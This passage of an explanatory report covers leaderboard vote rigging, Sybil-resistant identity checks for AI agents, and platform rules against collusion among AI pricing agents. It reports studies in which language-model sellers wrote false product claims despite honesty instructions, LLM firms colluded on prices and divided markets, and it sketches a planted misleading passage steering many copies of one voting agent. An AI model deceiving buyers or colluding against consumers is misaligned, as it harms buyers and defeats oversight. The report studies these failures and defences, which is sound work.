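A lead of 10 points means winning 51.4% of the time, so a small change in votes can move a model past several close rivals. If a model has won half of 10,000 votes against equally good opponents, about 300 false votes in its favour would raise its rating by 10 points. With 1,000 votes, about 30 would be enough.

To manipulate a leaderboard based on votes for unnamed answers, an attacker must first recognise which model wrote an answer. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could do this more than 95% of the time in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. In an offline simulation of the leaderboard, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking.

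Waiting for the target model to appear is slow, however. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, estimated that a given model takes part in only about 1% of comparisons, so an attacker would have to go through about 30,000 comparisons to cast 300 votes for it. But votes between two other models also affect the target's position, because the site calculates all ratings together. In tests on historical data, Min and colleagues improved a model's rank with only hundreds of votes by voting strategically in every comparison.

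The site's developers worked with Huang and colleagues on defences. They already blocked bots, limited how fast visitors could vote and looked for suspicious voters. They began to add logins and more tests for bots. Statistical checks work well against a careless attacker. For example, the chance of an account picking the same model in 20 out of 20 evenly matched comparisons by luck is about one in a million. But if an attacker spreads 300 votes across 300 accounts, no single account looks suspicious.

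Copied candidates can distort ratings even if all votes are honest. Suppose that model A wins 70% of its comparisons with B, B wins 70% against C, and C wins 60% against A. If every pair meets equally often, A leads with an average win rate of 55%, and B has 50%. When a copy of C enters, A's average falls to 50% and B's rises to 57%, so B takes the lead. Such circular results are probably rare or mild among real chatbots.

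A more practical advantage comes from testing many variants and publishing only the best result. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants and chance typically moves each rating by about 10 points. The best of the 27 will appear roughly 20 points better than it is. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test variants privately and choose which scores to disclose. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

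The operators replied that every developer was welcome to submit more models and that the site published scores only for models released to the public. If the site calculates the public score from new votes, the 20 points of luck disappear. But the company still benefits from finding the variant that the site's visitors like best, which may not be the most useful one. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place, although it differed from the version Meta had released. The operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their rules.

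### Many reports from one source

Copying can mislead people even if nobody is trying to cheat. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, compares two groups of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In one group, the analysts have separately studied the firm's accounts, its bank payments and its suppliers. In the other, all three have read the same credit report, so their three votes rest on only one source.

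Bara calls a report Z an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the question to the reports R that are already available. If Θ is the fact in question, the condition is

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0,

where I measures how much Z reveals about Θ to someone who already knows R. The definition doesn't depend on who wrote the report or how original it looks.

The reports themselves can't always reveal whether they are independent. Suppose that a default is as likely as not and that two agents, each right 70% of the time, both predict one. If they have worked independently, the chance of a default is

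0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5%.

If the second agent has copied the first, the probability is still 70%. Anyone who sees only the two predictions has to give the same answer whether or not the second agent copied, so that answer must be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of the two cases. Voting rules that resist false names face a similar problem, because they can't ignore an alias without also ignoring a genuine supporter.

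Bara tested the effect with a small language model that read invented memos about companies' quarterly revenue. Each memo contained enough figures to calculate the total, but the underlying data had some error. One method combined the model's estimates as if they were independent and gave a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. With one estimate per company, the range contained it 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, the range was much too narrow and contained it only 26% of the time. With 16 estimates from 16 different memos, the range contained it 93% of the time, so the number of estimates was not itself the problem.

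Reading the same memo again helped little because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two estimates, m estimates are worth

m/(1 + ρ × (m − 1))

independent ones. Bara's measurements imply a correlation of about 0.81, so the 32 estimates were worth only about 1.2 independent ones. A method that took account of both the shared memo and the model's repeated mistakes gave ranges that were right 94% to 95% of the time. Bara chose this correction after seeing that a simpler one had failed, but estimated it from separate data.

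An operator might try to filter out copies by looking for similar texts. Bara tested one such filter by giving the estimates different explanations, written in similar or dissimilar styles. Changing the style shifted the number of sources the filter detected by 1.4 on average, while increasing the actual number of sources from one to four shifted it by only 0.04. This was a deliberately difficult test of one filter, so it doesn't show how often such filters fail in ordinary use.

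Clone-robust aggregation is designed for operators who may have only the text of each report to go on. Bara cites Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), who study rules that give exact or near-identical reports no extra influence for their number. Such rules can stop a manipulator from flooding a system with copies, but they also discount independent witnesses who happen to agree, and they may miss a copy that is worded differently.

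The alternative is to record where each report comes from. This would have helped in Bara's experiment, but agents have a reason to hide a shared source if independent reports count for more. Bara leaves open how to design rules under which nobody gains by hiding one. Even honest records can miss a common cause, as when two datasets cover the same customers.

### Paying raters for honesty

If nobody can check a rating, an operator can compare it with other ratings, but simply rewarding agreement doesn't work. Suppose a product is as likely to be good as bad, and 85% of buyers like a good product while 45% like a bad one. If a buyer dislikes the product, there is still a 54% chance that the next buyer will like it. If she earns money by agreeing with the next buyer, she should lie and give a positive rating.

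Loiseau describes a remedy called peer prediction, in which the operator uses each buyer's rating to forecast another buyer's and pays the first buyer according to the forecast's accuracy. The forecast probability that the other rating is positive is 71% after a positive rating and 54% after a negative one. If the operator scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual result, each buyer does best by rating honestly as long as the others do too.

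But buyers do better if they all always give positive ratings. Each then scores −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 if all are honest. Loiseau considers this outcome less likely than honesty, which is reasonable for strangers who can't communicate. That judgment is much less reassuring if one person runs all the raters. Prost points out that peer prediction assumes that raters don't collude.

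### Penalising sellers who lie

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested reputation penalties in a simulated marketplace where language models write product listings. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features that the models added were false, although their instructions told them to be honest. The platform couldn't check these claims and saw only complaints, some of them mistaken. It reduced a seller's reputation by

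c × (1 + λ × r) × max(0, D − τ).

D is the share of buyers who complain, and τ is the share that the platform forgives. About 5% of satisfied buyers complained by mistake, so Yang and colleagues set τ at about 7.5%. The seller's reputation r lies between 0 and 1, and c sets the general severity. With λ at about 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with no reputation for the same excess of complaints. The penalty is larger for trusted sellers because buyers check their claims less carefully, so each complaint is a sign of more lying.

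Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a penalty that forgave no complaints. Buyers also benefited, because sellers with poor reputations sold less. But the penalty alone hardly changed how much the models lied. They became more honest only when each drop in reputation was followed by a short note asking them to reconsider their recent actions. The share of false claims then fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A general note shown at the same moments had almost no effect.

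Without a lasting reminder, the models went back to lying as soon as their reputations recovered. Johnson thinks this is likely because many agents remember nothing from one interaction to the next, so they can't learn from a penalty. He concludes that platforms should restrict what a penalised agent can do instead of relying on it to learn. The reminder also has to reach the seller's agent, and a seller who profits from lies may prefer to leave it out.

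Yang and colleagues left colluding sellers to future work, and a seller could use copied accounts to turn their penalty against honest competitors. An honest seller with 1,000 customers would receive about 50 mistaken complaints and lose no reputation for up to 75. A rival who adds more than 25 fake complaints would begin to damage her reputation, and the penalty is harshest for the most trusted sellers. If the platform accepts complaints only from buyers, the rival has to pay for a purchase to file each one. The platform would also have to give new sellers a low starting reputation to deter whitewashing, in which a seller abandons a damaged account and opens a new one.

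## What can identity checks prove about AI agents?

Identity checks can show that a human exists, that she holds only one account, or that a known company answers for an agent. No ordinary check can show that an agent decides independently of other agents. A reliable check needs someone other than the participants to run it, because they can't establish among themselves that each account belongs to a different party.

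### Why participants can't check one another

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers networks that give the same job to several computers so that one faulty machine does little harm. This protection fails if one owner runs all the machines under different names. Douceur showed that, without a central authority, an owner can always do this except under the unrealistic assumptions that participants have equal resources and coordinate their checks.

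Suppose each newcomer has to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer one minute. An owner whose machine is 50 times as fast can solve 50 puzzles in that minute and pass for 50 participants. If existing participants set their puzzles at different times, she can pass for several newcomers even with an ordinary machine, by solving the puzzles one after another under different names. Letting existing participants vouch for newcomers doesn't help once she controls enough of the participants. Identity checks on AI agents face similar limits on the open internet, which has no central governing authority, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*.

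An authority that certifies identities could in principle stop one party from posing as many. But Levine, Shields and Margolin point out in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* (2006) that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate. In practice, someone has to do this by hand or in person, which is expensive in a large system. The authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

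### What the common checks establish

The simplest checks prove very little. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that is easy for people and hard for programs. Conitzer and Yokoo note that it can stop a program from registering thousands of accounts, but not a person who registers several by hand. It is also the wrong test for a service that wants to admit AI agents. Limits on the number of accounts per internet address have to be generous, because many people can share one address. Researchers have tried to design a memory test that a person can pass only once, because her first attempt would confuse her on the second, but the results were far too unreliable for practical use.

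A service that records passport or identity card numbers will detect when the same number is used twice, and it knows whom to hold responsible. But this check excludes people without papers, and someone with two nationalities may be able to register twice with two passports. Conitzer and Yokoo expected that requiring such information would cause most online applications to fail, because users fear identity theft or want to stay anonymous.

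Biometric checks don't require identity documents. The operator scans a person's iris, for example, and compares it with every earlier scan. People have to visit a special device, and anyone whose eyes it can't read is excluded. The chance of a false match also grows with the size of the database. If two different people's scans match with a probability of one in a trillion, a newcomer to a database of a billion people has a 0.1% chance of matching a stranger and being rejected. If the scans leak, people can't replace their irises.

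People can also prove that they are distinct by being in different places at the same time. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) mentions pseudonym parties as one form of proof of personhood. Everyone who attends a party receives one token, and if all the parties take place at the same hour, nobody can collect two. The organisers don't need names, but they need honest staff at every location. Participants give up part of a day, and people who are ill, live far away or look after children may be unable to come.

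Using a social network to detect fake accounts is cheaper but less certain. Like SybilRank, this method relies on fake accounts having few links to genuine users, often only through their owner's real account. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a procedure in which the organiser starts from accounts she trusts. She bars every account that she could cut off from them by removing at most k others, where k is the largest number of people likely to conspire. If k is two, an account needs three separate chains of acquaintances to a trusted account. She then repeats the procedure on the remaining accounts, because the fake accounts she barred may have made others look better connected than they are.

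This excludes genuine newcomers with few contacts and requires the organiser to see who knows whom. It also assumes that users reject connection requests from strangers. An AI agent that accepts every request would give fake accounts the links they need.

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes a way to limit how many accounts each person can open without recording what she does online. An issuer, such as a government office, checks a person once and gives her at most one credential. She can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. Her pseudonym stays the same on that site but differs on other sites. The credential inherits the issuer's errors and exclusions. If a site accepts credentials from five issuers, one person may be able to open five accounts.

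| Check | A human exists | One account per human | Someone known answers for it | Independent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Only if programs can't solve it | No | No | No |
| Government document | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Iris scan | Yes | Within one database | No | No |
| Simultaneous events | Yes | Until the next event | No | No |
| Social network | Indirectly | Roughly | No | No |
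| Deposit | No | No, but extra accounts cost more | No | No |
| Personhood credential | Yes | Per issuer | No | No |
| Agent registry | No | No | If someone checks the operator | No |

### Credentials that change hands

All of these checks can fail if the person who passes them lets someone else use the account. A person who has no interest in a marketplace loses nothing by renting out her credential for it, so $5 a month may be enough to persuade her. A manipulator could then run 200 accounts, each belonging to a different real person, for $1,000 a month.

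Personhood checks still make manipulation harder, because the manipulator needs 200 accomplices instead of a script. If the issuer lets people cancel a credential and get a new one, a manipulator who rents credentials also risks losing an account at any time.

Strong privacy makes rented credentials harder to find. If nobody can link a person's pseudonyms across sites, no investigator can see that the same 200 credentials always turn up together. AI agents make detection harder still because people have good reason to give their credentials to software that acts for them. The site receives a valid credential from a program whether that program works for the credential's holder or for someone who has paid the holder.

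### Registered agents and their owners

A registry lets others look up an agent before they deal with it. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, has separate registries for identity, reputation and validation. An identity entry shows that whoever controls a certain cryptographic key has registered an agent. But anyone can create more keys, so one owner may have ten entries. Xia and colleagues describe another proposal, ERC-8126, which adds several layers of verification and a risk score from 0 to 100. They found that only two of the 13 Ethereum standards that directly concern AI agents were final, but note that developers already use many draft standards. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, published in August 2026, still lists agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

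A company can also sign a statement that it is responsible for an agent. Signing costs almost nothing, but someone has to check the company, and hobbyists without a company may be excluded. The statements can reveal business relationships, and a thief who steals the signing key can vouch for any number of agents. They may also provide little information about the principal. For example, a company that runs shopping agents for a million customers would sign for all of them. Counting companies would treat these customers as one participant, while counting agents would let a customer with ten agents count ten times.

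The number of agents registered on a site can be a poor guide to the number of people behind them. In early 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, claimed to have 1.5 million agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that the site's database listed only 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* repeats these figures and credits Wiz, so the owner count still rests on one company's reading of the site's records.

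Neither number is a count of distinct people. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone checked whether the 17,000 owners were different people, and an average of 88 agents per owner doesn't show how many the largest owners had. Reports of the leaked e-mail addresses don't establish the number of people either, since CTech's *Wiz finds major flaw in Moltbook* mentions more than 6,000 owners' addresses and Fortune (2026) mentions more than 35,000 addresses in all.

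According to Wiz, anyone could register millions of agents on the site with a simple loop, and humans could post as agents with a basic web request. The site's database also exposed about 1.5 million access tokens. Anyone who copied a token could act as the agent it belonged to, so even a correct record of the agent's owner would not have shown who wrote its posts.

### When does another account pay?

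If an organiser can't verify people, she can charge for accounts. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, consider a reward R that participants share in proportion to their accounts. Someone with x accounts, when the others have y in total and each account costs c, gains

R × x/(x + y) − c × x.

When a $10 reward is split equally among accounts that cost 10 cents each, a participant facing three others with one account each gains $2.40 with one account and $3.80 with two. Her best choice is 14 accounts, which gain her about $6.84. If all four participants reason this way, each ends up with about 19 accounts. Each still receives a quarter of the reward, but pays $1.90 for accounts and keeps only $0.60.

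To stop this, the organiser has to charge at least as much per account as a second account is worth. In the example, a second account raises a participant's share from a quarter to two fifths, a gain of $1.50. If she charges $1.50 per account, nobody opens a second one, but honest participants keep only $1 of their $2.50. With 100 participants, each share is worth 10 cents and the necessary fee is about 9.8 cents, so the fee takes almost the entire reward. She can't make the first account free, because without an identity check participants can present every account as their first.

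A refundable deposit is easier on honest participants because they get their money back unless the organiser wrongly accuses them. If the organiser detects one false account in ten and keeps its deposit, a $15 deposit costs a manipulator $1.50 per account on average. However, some people can't spare $15 while they wait for the refund.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also study rewards that shrink as more accounts appear. Such rewards can be as wasteful as the lottery Pan and colleagues constructed. If accounts are free and all receive the same amount, each additional account must cut the payment per account by at least half. If a single participant would receive $10, ten can receive only about 2 cents each.

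### One device for many accounts

These calculations assume that a manipulator pays the full price for every account. Maleki and colleagues call it identity amortization when she pays less because one phone number, device or other resource serves several accounts. If a device costs K and supports m accounts, and each account costs a further c, then g accounts cost

K × (g/m, rounded up) + c × g.

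Suppose a manipulator needs 200 accounts to decide a vote worth $5,000 to her. A device costs $50 and each registration costs $1.

| Accounts per device | Devices needed | Total cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | $10,200 | −$5,200 |
| 2 | 100 | $5,200 | −$200 |
| 3 | 67 | $3,550 | $1,450 |
| 10 | 20 | $1,200 | $3,800 |

An organiser who assumes each account costs $51 would consider the vote safe, but manipulation becomes profitable once three accounts can share a device. She could limit each device to two accounts, which adds no cost for people with one account but may exclude members of a family that shares a tablet. If ten accounts can share a device, she could instead raise the registration fee above $20, which every honest voter would also have to pay. Both remedies fail if the accounts can be reused, because ten votes worth $5,000 each would more than cover the cost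 of even 200 separate devices.

Maleki and colleagues applied their formula to Google accounts, using prices from 2013 and 2014. A verification code for one account cost 14 cents, and a SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents. They assumed that each SIM card could verify five accounts, because most abusive accounts belonged to groups of at least five that shared a number. Solving a CAPTCHA and opening an e-mail account added about half a cent per account. Sixty accounts cost $8.74 with separate codes but $2.02 to $5.38 with shared SIM cards. Sellers charged as little as 8.5 cents for a verified account, less than the 14.6-cent cost of verifying one separately. This fits the theory, although sellers might also have used cheaper sources, such as free internet phone numbers.

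Raising the price of verification codes can hurt honest users without affecting manipulators. If SIM cards cost 42 cents, for example, an honest user buys a code, while a manipulator buys SIM cards and avoids the higher price. A limit of three accounts per number would remove the manipulator's advantage.

In 2023, Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, relaxed a limit of this kind by raising the number of servers it accepts per internet address from two to eight. Maleki and colleagues calculated that a manipulator who wanted to run a quarter of the servers in one important role would then have needed 118 addresses instead of 469. The total cost fell by 8% to 72%, depending on the price of an address relative to the cost of running a server. They don't claim that anyone exploited the change, and the network's later growth offset some of the saving.

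### Checking only the accounts that matter

An organiser can avoid much of the work of verification by waiting until she has the votes or bids. *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* (Conitzer, 2007) proposes asking only some accounts for identification at that point. Someone with several accounts can respond for only one of them, since the organiser would notice if the same document were used twice. The organiser removes every account that doesn't respond and starts again with the rest.

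In a vote between two options, she checks enough of the winner's accounts to outnumber the loser's votes by one. If A leads B by 900 to 100, she checks 101 of A's accounts. If all 101 respond, A has more real supporters than B could have, and she doesn't need to check the other 899 accounts. If A leads by 501 to 499, she has to check 500.

Now suppose A leads by 60 to 40, but one person cast 25 of A's votes. The organiser asks for 41 identifications, but A has only 36 real supporters, so A can't win. The same method stops the earlier auction trick, in which a bidder beats a $100 offer for two goods by placing separate $80 bids from two accounts. If the organiser asks both accounts for identification, the bidder has to give up one, and the remaining $80 bid loses.

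Conitzer and Yokoo's general condition is that the organiser must check the identity of at least two accounts in every group that might belong to one person who profits from having several. An auction of many goods can have a great many such groups, and finding the smallest set of accounts to check is a separate problem.

The method singles out people because of how they voted, so the organiser learns who supported the winner. If A's supporters are more reluctant to identify themselves than B's, A may lose despite having more supporters. Personhood credentials would help with both problems, since a voter could show that she is a distinct person without giving her name. But a manipulator who can rent credentials quickly may wait to see which of her accounts the organiser picks, and then rent only as many as she needs.

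### Judging a vote that includes false accounts

An organiser can sometimes reduce the number of false accounts but not eliminate them. Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer (2012), in *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections*, ask how to choose between methods of reducing false accounts and how far to trust the election result. They assume that each voter independently ends up with a random number of accounts, and that the chosen method affects the probability of each number.

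Suppose *a* people prefer A, *b* people prefer B, and the number of accounts per person has mean μ and standard deviation σ. A's expected lead is (*a* − *b*) × μ votes, with a standard deviation of σ × √(*a* + *b*). In a large election, the chance of the right result therefore depends on the ratio of μ to σ. The table applies this to 5,100 people who prefer A and 4,900 who prefer B.

| Accounts per person | Average | Chance that A wins |
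|---|---|---|
| Everyone has 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 90% have 1, 10% have 11 | 2 | 91% |
| 99% have 1, 1% have 101 | 2 | 66% |
| 99% have 3, 1% have 101 | 4 | 79% |

Extra accounts do no harm if everyone has the same number, but they do when a few people have very many. An identity check that stops ordinary people, but not professionals, from holding extra accounts can therefore make a vote less reliable. In the table, the chance of the right result falls from 79% to 66% when 99% of the voters go from three accounts to one and the rest keep their 101.

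Waggoner and colleagues also propose a statistical test for the result. A simple test of this kind compares the lead with what chance could produce if the two options had equal support. If 10% of 10,000 voters have 11 accounts each and the rest have one, an evenly divided electorate would give A a lead of more than about 590 votes only 5% of the time. A lead of 400 among about 20,000 votes would therefore be weak evidence that most people prefer A.

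To apply such a test, the organiser needs a good estimate of how many accounts people have, perhaps from a small sample that she verifies thoroughly. The calculation also assumes that supporters of A and B are equally likely to open extra accounts, so its result would be badly misleading if one supporter of A had opened thousands.

### A thousand people and one agent

Suppose an organiser solves all these problems. A thousand people pass a strict check, nobody rents out a credential, and each person has exactly one vote. They all let the same agent vote for them, and the company that runs it has signed for every copy. If none of these people has given the agent instructions on a proposal, all thousand verified votes may reflect a single decision.

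A manipulator doesn't need false accounts to get these votes. Instead of renting a thousand credentials at $5 each, for $5,000 in total, she could put a misleading passage in the proposal. If it persuades one copy of the agent, it may persuade them all. She would write one passage to influence a thousand votes, much as someone can use one phone number for several accounts.

Comparing agents' models or votes can't show whether the agents decide independently. Two agents on the same model may follow detailed and conflicting instructions from their principals. One person could run ten agents on ten different models and have them disagree on questions she doesn't care about. A credential issued once also can't record whether an agent decides independently, because that can change from one vote to the next. A principal may give her agent precise instructions on her rent and none on the choice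 of an auditor.

The organiser can get better evidence by asking the people the agent represents. If the agent casts all 1,000 votes for A, she can pick 100 of those people at random and ask what they want. If only 55 of them choose A, support among the thousand is probably between 46% and 64%, so she should not treat the vote as unanimous. The people sampled would have to answer in person, because some would otherwise pass the question on to the agent.

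## Can platform rules, penalties and monitoring break up a cartel of agents?

In simulations, platforms lowered collusive prices by hiding expensive offers, and enforced fines reduced collusion far more than written prohibitions did. Fines lose most of their deterrent effect if a seller can abandon the fined account. Competition law in the United States and the European Union punishes agreements between rivals but mostly permits tacit collusion.

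Idowu and colleagues sort the measures people use against cartels into five groups: sanctions, leniency for members who confess, monitoring, market design and governance. Governance covers procedures such as rotating inspectors or making bidders certify that they have not consulted competitors. Each group has a counterpart for AI agents. For example, a platform could punish an agent by taking away its tools or message channels, or by restricting it to low-value deals.

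### Rewarding price cuts with visibility

An online marketplace decides which offers its visitors see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut prices. The simplest rule shows buyers only the cheapest seller and breaks ties at random.

The rule makes undercutting more profitable. In the two-seller market from the early pricing experiments, the cost is $1, the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.92. If 100 potential buyers visit per round and the platform shows both sellers, each earns about $34 at the monopoly price. A seller that cuts its price to $1.66 earns about $41, only a fifth more, because many buyers prefer the rival's product. Under the rule, sellers that both charge $1.92 each appear half the time and earn about $27 on average. A seller that cuts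 its price to $1.80 appears every time and earns about $55.

However, this rule alone won't stop patient sellers from colluding. The discount factor they need to sustain their best joint price rises only from about 0.39 to 0.5, and agents that reprice every day easily exceed that. Sellers can also take turns being the cheapest. If they keep colluding, buyers end up slightly worse off than without the rule, because the price falls only to about $1.80 and buyers can no longer choose between two products.

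A platform can go further by making visibility depend on past prices. Suppose that a seller who undercuts its rival keeps the top spot for T rounds, whatever the rival does. If the top spot is worth Π per round at the collusive price, undercutting brings in about Π × (1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ) before the rival can retaliate, while sharing the market forever brings in (Π/2)/(1 − δ). Undercutting is therefore better if

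δ^T < 1/2.

With ten protected rounds, sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.93 to keep colluding. But to stop a firm that values next year's dollar at 90 cents from colluding, the protection would have to last more than six years. A more practical rule would protect a seller until it raises its price or a rival offers a much lower one.

Johnson and colleagues find in theory that a platform can help buyers a great deal by steering them towards cheaper sellers, even if the sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. In their simulations with Q-learning programs, large gains sometimes required rules that depend on past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. Such rules made it harder for the programs to take turns and split the profits. The platform could benefit too, which gives it some reason to act against high prices even if it earns a commission on them.

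*Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) tested both kinds of rule in the two-seller market, with Q-learning sellers choosing among five prices. Both rules made buyers better off, and the one that used past prices helped more. But under both, buyers saw only one seller. Hiding one of two equally priced products hurts buyers about as much as a 17-cent price rise, according to the demand formula in these simulations.

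Brero and colleagues therefore let the platform learn a different kind of rule, which shows every seller whose price is below a threshold. The platform tried each rule for 50,000 rounds while the sellers adapted to it, and only then measured how well buyers did. The learned rules came close to the best possible result for buyers. Both sellers stayed visible and charged the lowest profitable price available to them, about $1.24. When the platform learned alongside the sellers and judged its rule after every round, the results were no better than with the rule based on past prices.

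A fixed threshold fails if costs change. When Brero and colleagues raised the sellers' cost to $1.38 or $1.67, the platform hid both sellers and buyers got nothing. A threshold that moved with the sellers' prices worked much better, especially after training in which sellers sometimes charged random prices. But a platform that accepts higher prices when costs rise may also accept them from a cartel, because in both cases all sellers raise prices together. These simulations had only two sellers, both simple learning programs, so they are weak evidence of how language models would respond.

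### What a penalty has to cost

Penalties deter collusion if their expected cost is at least as large as the gain. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, write this condition as

p × S ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability of detection, S is the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. Suppose that each member of a cartel earns an extra $10,000 a month and the platform has a 5% chance of detecting the cartel in any given month. The penalty must then be at least $200,000.

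Now suppose a seller can abandon its account and open another, and that rebuilding its reputation would cost $3,000. It would do that rather than pay a $200,000 fine, so its real penalty is $3,000, or $150 a month in expectation. Raising the fine to $2 million wouldn't change that. Even certain detection wouldn't deter this seller, because starting again costs less than it gains from one month of collusion.

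The platform can increase the real penalty by paying sellers late. If it always owes a seller $200,000 from recent sales, the seller loses that money by disappearing. But honest sellers also have to finance the delay, and small ones may not be able to afford it.

If a platform penalizes only the model, the principal can escape the penalty by switching to a new one. The platform can prevent this by fining the principal instead, but it must know who she is, which requires verifying identities at registration.

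*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) draws on a 2005 model by Harrington in which a fixed fine doesn't affect the price that an established cartel eventually settles on. The cartel pays the same fine for a small overcharge as for a large one, so the fine gives it no reason to moderate its prices. Damages that grow with the overcharge do lower the price.

### Penalties inside and outside the agent

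Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, put the penalty into the learning program. They simulated two platforms that each used Q-learning to set one price for buyers and another for sellers, as a video-game marketplace might. Users valued a platform more if more people joined it. In two markets where this effect was strong, the platforms' profits rose more than 70% of the way from the competitive level to the joint monopoly level.

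Chica and colleagues then changed how the programs learned. After each round, a program subtracted a penalty from its reward, equal to a coefficient ρ times the amount by which its prices exceeded the average of the two platforms. With ρ at about 0.2 in one market and 0.3 in the other, collusion fell to about 30%, the level they had found in markets where users didn't care how many others joined. Larger penalties eliminated collusion, and extreme ones pushed profits below the competitive level.

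A cartel whose members all charge the same high price pays no penalty under this formula, because no member is above the average. If one of two platforms charges $10 and the other $8, the first is $1 above the average and loses ρ × $1. The penalty makes collusion harder to reach because it falls on a platform that raises its price first or fails to follow a price cut.

This remedy requires control of the agents, not just the market. No firm has a reason to install a penalty that its competitors can leave out, and Chica and colleagues say the method works only if regulators enforce it. A marketplace could instead charge the penalty as a fee without changing anyone's software, but then a seller with a better and more expensive product would also pay it. The right value of ρ also depends on the market, so someone would have to estimate it for each one.

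Garra tested a penalty imposed by a simulated regulator. Two sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1 competed in the same market and with the same two prompts that Fish and colleagues had used. After each round, the regulator calculated a probability of detection from the average price, multiplied it by each seller's accumulated overcharges, and subtracted the result from that seller's profit. The agents saw only their reduced profits. In other runs, Garra either warned the agents in the prompt that the market was under observation or added a third seller that charged random prices around $1.47.

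The table gives the results for the profit prompt, which led to the higher prices. The last column shows how far the price had moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level.

| Measure | Average price | Competitive price | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 | 57% |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 1.47 | 24% |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 1.47 | 8% |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.38 | −37% |

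The third seller had the largest effect, but part of that effect was ordinary competition for customers. The third seller also pushed prices so low that either of the other sellers could have earned more by raising its own price. To copy this measure, a regulator would have to bring a real business into the market.

The hidden penalty is easier to imagine as policy, but it took only a few percent of the sellers' profits and applied whenever prices were too high, while real authorities fine rarely and heavily. An agent that judges its prices by recent profits might collude for years without a fine, and when one came, it might not connect the fine with its prices. Each result also rests on only seven runs with one model, and Garra calls the results exploratory.

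### Written rules and enforced rules

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written prohibition with enforced rules in 270 simulated markets. In each, two firms run by language models repeatedly decided how much of two products to make, and the more they made, the lower the prices. Suppose one firm can make the first product for $40 and the second for $50, its rival's costs are the reverse, and nobody will pay more than $100 for either. If the firms compete, both make both products and sell them for about $63. If each makes only the product it can make for $40, each can charge $70 and earn about 25% more profit.

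The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairs, three of the same model and three mixed. Each pair played 15 times under each of three conditions. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, the prompt prohibited coordination, dividing the market and restricting output, and included a notice that someone might be monitoring the firms. In the third, a program monitored the quantities and responded to signs of collusion with a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a temporary ban. Firms could regain good standing by diversifying their production.

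Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 to 4 by how much the firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with the competitive equilibrium.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
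| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written prohibition had hardly any effect overall, and the small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. The effect also varied by model, with the average score falling from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok firms but rising from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT firms. Garra's warning seemed to work better, so instructions may help in some markets, but a platform can't rely on them.

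The enforced rules lowered the average score for all six pairs. The deterrence condition may explain why the fines were large enough. In the example with prices of $63 and $70, collusion accounts for about a fifth of a colluding firm's profit. A 35% fine makes collusion unprofitable if it is imposed in at least 56% of rounds, and a 100% fine does so if imposed in at least 20%.

Yet most firms did not comply from the start. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 bans. The agents apparently adjusted as the sanctions arrived. That is possible in a simulation with a sanction every few rounds, but much harder in a market where cases take years.

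The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of better instructions. Under the enforced rules, each firm received a notice every round that stated its current status and advised it to diversify. Firms in the second condition got only a fixed text, and no group received the notices without the fines. This matters because in the marketplace that Yang and colleagues tested, a reputation penalty made models more honest only when a short note came with it.

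The score also measured much the same things that the program punished. Firms could have satisfied the program by making both products while restricting the output of each. Total profit fell by 16%, but part of that drop came from the fines, so it doesn't show how much buyers saved.

### Rewarding the first to confess

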